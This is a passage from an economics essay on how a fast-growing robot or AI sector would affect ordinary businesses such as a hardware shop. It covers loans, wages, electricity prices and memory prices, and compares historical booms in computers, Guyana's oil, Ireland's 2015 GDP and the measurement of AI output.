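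The new sector would have less use for existing buildings and machines. Binder also modeled tearing them down and reusing their parts. Even if nothing was lost in the process, this brought the first doubling of utilities forward by only a few months. Most existing equipment is already making things people need, and much of the remaining capital is housing, which is of little use for building a steelworks. Having households delay buying cars and appliances also made almost no difference, because durable goods are less than 2% of consumption.

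### The shop's loan

Suppose a hardware shop wants to borrow $100,000 for a refit that would bring in an extra $8,000 a year. The loan is reasonable when interest rates are 5%. But if anyone can buy shares in robot factories that earn 100% a year, the same money would earn $100,000 in a year, and nobody would lend to the shop for less. The owner would still mend a broken lock, since that pays for itself within weeks, but would put off almost everything else.

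In Trammell and Korinek's model of a robot-only sector beside an ordinary one, ordinary industries first shrink until their remaining equipment earns as much as robots do, then stay the same while the robot sector grows. Suppose ordinary equipment now earns 8% after subtracting 5% for wear, robots earn 100% after the same wear, and equipment accounts for a third of ordinary production. Ordinary industries would then keep only about 4% of their equipment and 35% of their output, and wages would fall to 35% of their current level.

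In an essay on automation and wages, Trammell uses the same model to show that wages would fall toward zero if robots kept getting more productive without limit, but would rise if the technology that helps human workers improved just as fast.

Ordinary industries would shrink gradually, because their existing equipment, such as a shop's shelves, can't be turned into equipment for the robot sector. If they lose equipment only as it wears out, at 5% a year, the size of the decline depends on how long the boom lasts. In Patel's desert scenario, the robot sector grows a thousandfold in 18 months, and ordinary industries would lose about 7% of their equipment and 2.5% of their output in that time. If the robot sector instead doubled once a year, the same growth would take ten years, and ordinary industries would lose 40% of their equipment and 16% of their output. Very fast growth therefore makes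 the desert scenario more believable, at least on this point, because the rest of the economy has less time to change.

The shop would also be safer if outsiders couldn't invest in the robot sector. If the sector's owners financed everything from their own profits, the shop's bank would have no better use for its money than before. But interest rates could rise even before any robot factories opened, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. The economist Basil Halperin discusses the possibility of such an early rise in *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast.

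### The shop's staff

The new sector would probably push up some wages at first, because people would have to build it. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers produce AI, whereas many models treat it simply as a kind of capital. As AI becomes more productive, workers leave ordinary production to make more of it. Pay rises most clearly for people whose work AI can't replace, since both AI developers and ordinary firms that use AI need them. For example, a shop assistant who trained as an electrician might return to electrical work.

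Later, wages could rise or fall. Trammell compares several ways machines and people might combine. In the formulas below, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the productivity of each machine and each worker. All three cases start with machines and people contributing equally (AK = BL), and then the number of machines grows 101-fold.

| How machines and people combine | Formula for output | Wage afterwards (start = 1) |
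|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people but also help them a little | (√AK + √BL)² | 5.5 |
| Machines replace people perfectly | AK + BL | 1 |
| The same, but land and resources are scarce | √(AK + BL) | 0.14 |

In the first case, labour's share of income falls from a half to 9%, yet each worker earns more than five times as much. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a fall in labour's share has usually been compatible with rising wages. They show that, for any amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a particular labour share. If labour's share is above that level, further automation raises wages.

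The outcome in every row except perhaps the middle one would be bad for the shop. If wages rose fivefold, an hour of plumbing advice would become very expensive compared with the pipes. If wages fell to a seventh, the shop could hire cheaply, but customers who lived on their wages could buy very little.

The third row shows why resources matter so much. Trammell thinks the effect is weak today, because only a small share of income goes to natural resources. But he limits this judgement to economies not too different from the present one, and an economy whose robot sector had grown ten-thousandfold would be very different.

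### Rent, power and rich customers

Land in a desert is cheap, but the mines, ports and power lines of a robot sector couldn't all be in deserts. An ordinary shop would face higher rent and electricity bills as a result. If it had sales of $1 million a year and spent $80,000 on rent and $20,000 on electricity, and both doubled, it would have to charge 10% more to make the same profit. If the robot sector built its own power stations on land nobody else wanted, rent and electricity prices might hardly change, though turbines and copper wire could still become more expensive.

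The owners of the robot sector might also spend some of their profits on ordinary goods and services, as oil money can reach shops and builders in a small country such as Guyana. Restaurants that were already full would mostly raise their prices. Besiroglu's company, Mechanize, goes further in *Life after work*, arguing that full automation would make the world so rich that even a small holding of shares or property would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. The company, which sells automation, concedes that people who own almost nothing could be left out.

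The economist Branko Milanovic expects a second sector to grow beside the automated one. His examples in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* are sport, nursing, fine cooking and bartending, which would become more valuable when skilled people did them. AI might replace thousands of ordinary teachers, but demand for very good ones would rise. A hardware shop might survive by offering advice from someone who had renovated many old houses, but it would then be quite a different business.

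### Robots behind the counter

A robot that can run the shop would do the most to end the separation. If the shop is open 60 hours a week and pays $30 an hour for one person at the counter, it spends $93,600 a year on that labor. A capable robot at Binder's price of $30,000 would pay for itself in under four months.

Whether anyone would send a robot to work in a shop depends on what it could do in the desert. At Patel's pace of 10,000% growth a year, the resources that make one robot would become enough for 101 if they stayed in the robot sector. The 100 extra robots would be worth more than the shop's $93,600 in wages as long as each sold for more than about $940 a year later, so robots would stay in the desert until they were very cheap. At Binder's pace of one doubling a year, the same resources would produce only one extra robot, which would have to sell for more than $93,600 to make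 staying worthwhile. Robots would therefore move into shops as soon as they were good enough.

Binder's 71-industry model contains a similar result, which economists call the turnpike theorem. Whatever final product people want, whether shoes or electricity, the best plan over a long enough period is to first expand the industries that make machines, then switch to making the final product near the end.

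If a robot economy in the desert started with the 16,000 humanoids that companies built in 2025 and grew 10,000% a year, it would have as many robots as there are workers in the world in less than three years. Ordinary industries might see very little change for two years, and then large numbers of cheap robots could arrive within months.

### Prices during the AI build-out

The construction of AI data centres is a small test of how a fast-growing sector affects other industries. The data centres buy nearly everything from those industries, so they resemble a robot sector at its very beginning.

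Memory chips show the largest effect. Global revenue from DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to data from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue per unit was therefore about four and a half times its level a year earlier. Some of that increase may reflect a shift to more expensive chips, since manufacturers have moved production to the high-bandwidth memory that AI uses.

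The AI boom has shrunk the consumer electronics industry just by outbidding it for one component, memory chips. In *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026), a Hong Kong computer dealer told the news agency AFP that 16 gigabytes of memory used to cost HK$300 to HK$400 and had reached HK$1,500. His business had halved since prices began to rise, as customers waited or settled for less. Shipments of the main processor chips for mobile phones also fell by nearly 20% in 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*. Samsung's chief financial officer expected the memory shortage to deepen in 2027 and last through 2028.

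The best data on electricity come from PJM, which runs the power grid for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey regulator's report, gives the price of this capacity as $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in mid-2024 and $269.92 for the following year. The price has stayed above $320 in the three auctions since.

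PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). That is about $110 for each of the region's roughly 67 million people per year of capacity, though businesses pay part of it. The estimate includes data centres that PJM expects but nobody has built yet. In November 2026, consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Expected growth in one sector can therefore raise other customers' electricity bills before that sector uses any of the power.

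Capacity is only part of the cost of electricity. All wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% from 2024, according to Utility Dive. Costs rose another 46% in the part of 2026 covered by *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). Data centres accounted for 46% of capacity charges but 9% of wholesale costs, so it would be a mistake to blame them for the whole increase.

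These effects are severe but narrow. The gap between nominal and real American growth in the third quarter of 2026 implies that prices across the economy rose at an annual rate of only about 1.8%. A boom worth a couple of percent of GDP has roughly quadrupled the price of memory without causing general inflation. The main difference between the goods in short supply and the rest seems to be how quickly producers can expand, since new chip plants and power stations take years to build. A robot sector that still bought chips and power from outside would cause similar shortages, and in Patel's desert its demand would double every 55 days.

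### Keeping the two apart

If a robot sector would disturb ordinary industries, governments could try to separate the two, for example by stopping trade between them. A robot sector that couldn't buy machinery from outside wouldn't drive up machinery prices, but it would grow more slowly at first. If it started at a thousandth of the size of the old economy and received nothing more from outside, it would take 11.5 years to catch up at the pace in the first table, compared with 4.5 years if it started from nothing but had 13% of GDP invested in it. People outside would go without cheap robot-made goods while the barrier lasted.

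Governments could instead stop people from investing in the robot sector. That would deal with the shop's loan directly and keep equipment with the workers who use it. But savers would miss out on much higher returns. After five years, $10,000 becomes about $14,700 at 8% a year and $320,000 at 100%. A country would find it very hard to keep such a rule once voters saw how much more pensions were worth in neighbouring countries.

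PJM is trying a milder kind of separation. According to BTW Media, its monitor wants new data centres either to bring their own power stations or to buy capacity separately under 15-year contracts, so that other customers don't pay for them. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reports that PJM has also responded with rules for cutting off power to data centres and a special purchase of backup capacity. These measures can protect a shop's electricity bill, but a data centre with its own power station still needs a turbine, and competes for it with the utility that supplies the shop.

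Price caps have lowered costs but have not fixed the shortage. A cap and floor agreed with Pennsylvania's governor reduced capacity costs by $13.1 billion over two auctions, according to the monitor's estimate in Utility Dive. But in the second auction, PJM secured 6,517 megawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability standard, leaving customers at greater risk of blackouts. PJM blames the shortfall on the surge in data-centre demand and on supply-chain problems.

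A state could also ban robots from its shops, farms and building sites. Binder expects the factories to move to neighbouring states, which would collect the profits, and he argued in the interview with Moorhouse that competition makes this kind of restraint unstable. His argument is good against a ban on robot factories but weaker against a ban on robot shop assistants, because a state could allow and tax the factories while keeping human shop assistants. Prices would then be higher and queues longer.

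ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform* on LessWrong, suggested that people could always leave and build an economy like that of 2025 somewhere else, if they didn't have to compete with machines for land or energy. In Trammell's example of falling wages, workers would do far better if they were walled off from the robot economy, because their equipment would stay with them. Another user objected that all land is either uninhabitable or belongs to a state. ParrotRobot answered that people could buy a small territory before their work lost its value.

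A town of 50,000 people can run its own bakeries and schools, but it can't make its own antibiotics or memory chips, so it would need to trade with the outside to live as people did in 2025. It could pay with its savings, or with things that people elsewhere preferred to buy from humans. Communities that chose a simpler life would need less from outside, but they would still need land. If a robot company offered ten times the usual price for a hardware shop's site, a shopkeeper who owned the site could refuse, but a landlord would probably sell.

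## Sectors that have already outrun the rest

No country has a robot economy yet, but several have had one sector that grew many times as fast as the rest of the economy. The table compares four of these cases.

| Sector | Its growth per year | Its share of the total | Growth of the total | Growth of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics in US manufacturing, 1997–2007 | 22% | 10–13% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
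| Oil in Guyana, 2019–2024 | about 70% | well over half by 2024 | 40% | 6% |
| Manufacturing in Ireland, 2015 | nearly 100% | over a third, up from a fifth | about 25% | under 5% |
| AI in the United States, 2025 | 145% in dollars, 2,658% adjusted for quality | 0.8% | 2.1% | about 2% |

Guyana's oil growth is in barrels a day from 2020. The last figure for Ireland is the growth of household spending.

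### Computers and chips

In 1980, final sales of American computers grew 62% after adjusting for quality, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026). The US economy shrank slightly that year. Computers made up about half a percent of output, so they added only 0.32 percentage points to growth, according to the bureau's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026).

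Between 1978 and 1988, computer sales grew 23-fold while the economy grew 35%. Without computers, the economy would have grown an average of 2.8% a year instead of 3.1%. Computers' share of output rose from about 0.4% to 0.9% over the decade, estimated by dividing their contribution to growth each year by the growth in their sales. If lower prices alone caused this rise, the elasticity of substitution was about 1.4, well above the values that Jones and Tonetti use. But computers were also new, and the share may have risen partly because businesses were still finding uses for them.

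These growth rates depend on counting a fast computer as more output than a slow one. Until 1985, BEA assumed that computer prices never changed. It then worked with IBM on a hedonic price index, which estimates how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, and tracks the price of a machine whose features stay the same. According to BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026), computing equipment that cost $100 in 2017 would have cost about $814,000 in 1959.

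Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, checked whether such adjustments exaggerate growth. From 1995 to 1999, the average price of a personal computer fell about 8% a year, while BEA's adjusted price fell 33% a year. They calculated that counting the difference as extra output added at most a quarter of a percentage point to annual GDP growth. They also compared hedonic indexes with a simpler method that follows the prices of unchanged models. For desktop computers, the two methods gave similar declines, 31.0% and 30.6% a year, because sellers have to cut the price of an old model when a better one arrives.

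Computers' contribution to economic growth was largest in the late 1990s. Their prices began to fall faster, and computer investment took a growing share of GDP, according to *Computer Technology and Productivity Growth* (2002), a Congressional Budget Office paper. Landefeld and Grimm attribute 0.68 percentage points of the 4.15% annual growth in 1995–99 to investment in computers and software. Chips alone accounted for up to 2.9% of American economic growth from 1960 to 2007, about seven times their share of the economy, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2014).

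The computer and electronics sector had a much larger effect on manufacturing, where its share was larger. Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon (2015), in *Measuring Manufacturing*, found that computers and electronics grew 22% a year from 1997 to 2007, while no other manufacturing industry reached 5%. Without them, American manufacturing grew 1.2% a year instead of 3.6%. In Oregon, which makes a lot of chips, manufacturing output grew 15.1% a year, but only 1.1% without computers and electronics.

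Outside the fast-growing sector, American manufacturing produced about 5% less in 2011 than in 2000, and manufacturers as a whole had cut more than five million jobs, even though many people took the national total as a sign that manufacturing was thriving. The fast-growing sector wasn't building large numbers of factories in the country either. The official price of microprocessors fell 52% a year between 1997 and 2011, so a plant that sold the same number of better chips at the same price would have more than doubled its real output every year. Houseman and colleagues attribute most of the growth to better product design, and note that companies were moving production to Asia at the same time.

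American productivity growth slowed again after 2004. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found no evidence that mismeasured technology could explain the slowdown. They also tested for the cost disease, but keeping every industry's share at its 1987 level made little difference. The growing share of slow industries therefore wasn't the main reason for this slowdown, though slow industries may well limit total growth in the long run.

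### Guyana's oil

Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people on the north coast of South America, has grown faster than any other economy in recent years. A group led by ExxonMobil began pumping oil off its coast in December 2019, and production rose from about 75,000 barrels a day in 2020 to about 616,000 in 2024. According to figures from the IMF and Guyana's government, real GDP grew by roughly 44%, 20%, 63%, 34% and 44% in the years 2020 to 2024, reaching 5.4 times its 2019 level.

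Unlike computers, Guyana's oil kept its value as production grew. The country pumps less than 1% of the world's oil, so its companies could sell eight times as much without pushing down the price. Oil therefore came to dominate Guyana's GDP within a few years, much as the fast sector does in the earlier calculation where buyers treat its output as a perfect substitute for everything else. A robot economy that exported steel or machinery could do the same while it was small, but not once it supplied a large part of the world market.

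The rest of Guyana's economy changed a great deal. Output outside the oil sector fell by about 7% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, then grew by about 5%, 12%, 12% and 13% over the next four years. In total, it rose 37% over the five years. The government spent much of its oil money on roads, bridges and hospitals, and the construction industry boomed.

GDP also overstates how much of the oil money stays in Guyana, because it includes the value that foreign companies add by producing oil there. Under the original contract, the companies can keep up to three-quarters of each year's revenue to recover their costs. The government receives half of what is left, plus a 2% royalty on revenue, so its share is about 14.5% as long as the companies claim the maximum.

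### Ireland in 2015

In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that GDP had grown 26.3% in 2015, a figure later revised to about 25%. Manufacturing nearly doubled, which was more than new factories could explain. Household spending rose by less than 5%, and employment by less than 3%.

The statistics office explained that multinational companies had moved assets to Ireland, mainly intellectual property but also some leased aircraft. Ireland's capital stock grew by about €300 billion, more than a year's GDP. The office kept the companies' names confidential, but economists later identified Apple as the most important.

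Moving a patent to a country can raise that country's GDP. Suppose an Irish subsidiary owns the design of a phone. It pays a factory in China $200 to make each phone and sells the phones in Germany for $600. Under the ownership rules that Ireland follows, the sale is an Irish export and the factory's fee is an import. The remaining $400 counts towards Irish GDP, even though the phone never enters Ireland. If a subsidiary in another country owned the design, Ireland would record neither the export nor the import.

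The office now also publishes a modified measure of national income, which leaves out items such as the depreciation of foreign-owned intellectual property and leased aircraft. In 2015, this measure was about two-thirds of GDP. A robot company could cause a similar problem, because much of its value might lie in software that it could register anywhere. If it moved that software to a new country, that country's GDP could jump even if the number of robots there stayed the same.

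### How Korinek and McKelvey measure AI

AI is the closest of the four cases to Patel's desert, at least in its reported growth rate. Korinek and McKelvey start with the electricity used by American AI data centres and use the power consumption of each type of chip to estimate how many hours the chips ran. They find that total computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip in Besiroglu's payback estimate, in 2023 to 3.4 million in 2024 and 10.7 million in 2025, or more than 200% a year.

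They then multiply the hours by each type of chip's rental price. This gives computing worth $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growth of over 140% a year. Capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. As a check, they make a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales, which agrees once they allow for the difference in geography.

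Companies use some of this computing to train models and some for inference, or running finished models for users. Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split because outsiders have very little information about the actual one. They then adjust for quality, which accounts for most of the growth.

The estimate for inference uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. It compares the price of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance from month to month. The price of a given amount of text fell by 97% a year. But models also wrote answers about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell by only 94%. A dollar therefore bought 16 times as much inference as a year earlier. Since spending also grew 2.4-fold, real output grew 39-fold.

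By one estimate, the computing needed in training to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Combined with the threefold growth in computing, this makes real training output grow about ninefold a year.

AI GDP also requires estimates of what the sector sells and what it buys from people. Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies earn 1.5 times what they spend on computing for inference. For 2025, they arrive at

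$110 billion (training) + $164 billion (AI services) − $12 billion (electricity) − $11 billion (labour) = $251 billion

In this accounting, training counts as investment because a trained model keeps producing answers. The chips and buildings count as imports from the human economy, so installing them adds nothing to AI GDP.

### How much depends on quality

AI GDP in dollars grew 145% in 2025. How fast it grew in real terms depends on how quickly its price fell:

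| Assumed fall in the price of AI output | Real growth of AI GDP | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145% | 9 months |
| 25% a year | 226% | 7 months |
| 50% a year | 389% | 5 months |
| 75% a year | 878% | 4 months |
| 91% a year | about 2,600% | 11 weeks |

The last row is close to what Korinek and McKelvey find for AI GDP as a whole. At that rate, output doubles almost five times a year. Higher spending accounts for only about 1.3 of those doublings, and falling prices account for the rest. Even a 25% price decline would be unusually fast by the standards of official statistics.

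The price data seem reasonably sound. Tracking the price of the cheapest AI model at a fixed level of performance is similar to tracking the prices of unchanged computer models, which gave the same answer as BEA's more complicated method. The value of the extra output is much less clear. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot and asks it ten questions a day. A year later, they pay the same amount and ask as many questions, but get better answers. By the inference index, they are consuming 16 times as much AI, and after two years 256 times as much, but few people would say their chatbot had become that much more useful.

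Even so, AI is growing very fast by any of these measures. Computing capacity more than tripled in 2025, and that figure doesn't depend on benchmarks. But this growth factor is still about a thirtieth of the one in Patel's desert, where everything grows 101-fold in a year.

### Why the total hardly shows it

US real GDP grew 2.1% in 2025, and the AI sector accounted for only about 0.8% of the economy's dollar output. Korinek and McKelvey compare AI to a country that exports more and more while the price of its exports collapses.

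Much of AI's output is also used to produce other goods and services. If a law firm uses better AI but charges its clients the same, real GDP rises only if statisticians notice that the legal advice has improved. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound of 4 percentage points for 2025 is sensitive to the formula used. If all of AI's real growth counted as final output, AI would add about 5 points to GDP growth under Fisher's formula applied once a year, but less than 2 with continuously updated weights.

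Official statistics can't easily isolate AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that BEA's detailed tables have no product category for AI alone, even though they separate three kinds of circular saw blade for woodworking. AI chips are counted with other chips, and AI software with other software. Collecting new data would take many years, so the paper suggests using company accounts and private sources for now.

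Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to become more visible if it begins to replace people. Better chips and free internet services helped people do things, so their effect was limited by the number of people and the hours in a day. An AI that could do a whole job would compete with human workers instead of last year's AI, so its price might fall more slowly. That could last a while if computing were scarce. But if many companies could supply such an AI, competition would push its price towards the cost of running it, regardless of what a human would charge.

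Other industries have changed little so far. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), divides industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown somewhat faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly consistent. The note describes the evidence as typical of a construction phase, with rapid investment and limited effects on jobs.

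Estimates of how much the construction itself adds to growth vary widely. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*, largely because so much of the money went abroad. Wachter and Wachter cite a Pantheon Macroeconomics estimate that AI accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in the year to late 2025. That estimate also implies that other corporate equipment investment was shrinking. This fits the idea that a booming sector takes resources from other sectors, although firms might have had other reasons to invest less.

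### The missing value of Nvidia's chips

Imports explain only part of the gap, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but companies in Taiwan and elsewhere make them, and Nvidia usually sells them abroad to firms that assemble servers. Much of the value Nvidia adds never appears in American GDP.

In a simplified example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys it, as part of a server, for $50,000.

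| | What GDP should include | What it includes now |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports of Nvidia's contribution | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports of the finished server | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The chip doesn't cross the American border when Nvidia sells it, so customs officials record no export. Nobody pays Nvidia separately for the chip's design, so the statistics don't include an export of intellectual property either. GDP counts Nvidia's research spending as investment, but not the much larger value that the research later produces. Taiwan correctly leaves Nvidia's profit out of its GDP, so no country's GDP includes it.

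This is roughly the reverse of what happened in Ireland. The Irish office counts goods that Irish companies own and have made abroad as Irish exports, but BEA doesn't do the same for American companies. BEA told Epoch AI that the data this would require are hard to collect. Critics had also objected that counting foreign-made goods as American exports would undermine efforts to bring manufacturing home.

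Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's American operating profit that recent GDP growth has been understated by about 0.3 percentage points. If Nvidia's profits kept growing exponentially, the gap would approach two points by the end of 2028. The 0.3-point estimate is plausible, although profit only approximates the value missing from GDP. The two-point projection assumes that one company's extraordinary success will continue, and a rival's chips or a fall in Nvidia's margins could easily prevent that.

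Nvidia's profit does appear in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and other income instead of spending. Gross domestic income should in theory equal GDP, but in the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.9% lower despite including Nvidia's profit, so the accounts contain other errors of at least similar size.

The error has grown along with the AI boom. Data centres and equipment for AI made up about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% from 2015 to 2022. Yet computers added only 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. The bureau's price index for computing equipment has risen about 6% since 2021, after falling for most of its history.

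### What the spending implies about the future

Wachter and Wachter use the investment boom to estimate how productive technology companies expect AI to become. The five largest spenders invested about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023. Wachter and Wachter estimate that these companies will invest $1.09 trillion in 2027, or 3.4% of American GDP. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

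Their model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. Each produces

Y = z^(1 − α) K^α

where z is the sector's productivity, K is its capital and α is capital's share of income. If AI's productivity suddenly doubles, companies want twice as much AI capital, and once they have it, output doubles as well. The size of the investment boom therefore reveals the size of the productivity jump that would justify it, which turns out to be about 2.7-fold.

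Wachter and Wachter then suppose that in each of two later years there is a 50% chance of another jump of the same size. The chance of no further jump is therefore 25%, of one jump 50%, and of two jumps 25%. By 2030, AI would have added a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP growth and would make up 8% to 39% of the economy. For the most extreme scenario, their introduction gives about 40 points rather than 58.

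Simple arithmetic gives results close to the wider range. If a sector that starts at 3% of the economy grows 2.7-fold, it adds about 5% to the total. If it grows 2.7-fold three times in a row, it becomes about 20 times as large and adds about 56%. These figures assume that AI's output keeps its value as it multiplies, as Guyana's oil did. If its price falls as computer prices did, the same growth in output adds much less.

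The model also keeps the rest of the economy unchanged almost by design. In the model, investors around the world supply as much capital as the AI sector demands at a fixed rate of return, so a hardware shop's loan never gets more expensive. A real boom that took 39% of the economy would probably raise the interest rate on that loan.

The estimate also assumes the companies are investing wisely. Telecommunications companies invested heavily in the 1990s too, and many later went bankrupt. A company might build data centres mainly because it fears falling behind its rivals. The spending is therefore better evidence of what executives are willing to bet on than of what AI will produce.

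### Stanford's indicators of explosive growth

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 statistics that should change if machines start to drive explosive growth. The list builds on one by the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded in 2021 that no such change was near. In the July 1, 2026 update, six indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence, but the lab saw no decisive sign of one.

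| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Output growth, total factor productivity, labour productivity, energy use, capital's share of spending on electronics after tracing all suppliers, the highest such share in any industry |
| Mild | Real interest rates, electricity generation, information equipment's share of business equipment, software's share of software and research assets |
| Strong | Capital's share of income, software and research as a share of business assets |

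The lab's own notes describe both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. An indicator can count as strong evidence without rising faster than before, because the lab compares it with a flat trend. For each indicator, the lab estimates a trend from data up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It calls the evidence strong if the latest figure is above 95% of the simulations, and mild if it is above 80%.

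If all 12 trends had gone flat, we would expect two or three indicators to reach at least the mild category by chance, but six did. Several of the six measure similar things, such as the growing importance of software and computers, so they aren't six separate pieces of evidence.

Trammell has also calculated the two most useful indicators of a robot economy, the capital share in electronics and the highest capital share in any industry. In a self-sufficient sector, the capital share would approach 100%. The share in electronics is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and lower than it was earlier this century.

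Industry statistics could still miss a small robot economy. If its factories were classified in the same industry as ordinary machine builders, the statistics would average the two together. A robot firm with 1% of an industry's sales could run entirely without people and raise the industry's capital share by less than a percentage point.

### Which of them could copy itself?

Ireland's 2015 boom has the least in common with a self-replicating sector, because it came from companies moving the ownership of assets from one country to another, which they could do only once for each asset. It is mainly relevant as a warning about using national GDP to detect growth in a robot sector.

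Guyana's oil output physically grew, but oil wells can't produce more oil wells. Production rose in steps as shipyards in Asia finished huge floating platforms, and each field will eventually run dry. Guyana still shows how quickly a new sector can dominate GDP if its prices hold up, and how hard it is for a small economy around it to stay the same.

Computers come somewhat closer, since engineers use them to design better computers. But people still did most of the design work, and the chip plants depended on suppliers in many other industries. Computers are a better guide to what happens to total output when a fast-growing sector's prices collapse.

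AI comes closest to being a self-replicating sector, though mainly in its software. Researchers use AI tools to develop new models, which make the next round of work more productive. Korinek and McKelvey count those tools as output that the AI sector itself consumes. Ordinary industries still supply the chips and buildings, so the sector does not yet reproduce its physical parts.

The AI sector also depends on money from outside. In 2025, the five largest technology companies spent $381 billion on buildings and equipment, while American AI services earned an estimated $164 billion. The spending figure includes projects abroad and things other than AI, but the gap is large enough to suggest that AI couldn't yet pay for its own expansion. If chip makers stopped delivering, the models could keep improving for a while, but the sector's computing capacity would stop growing almost immediately.
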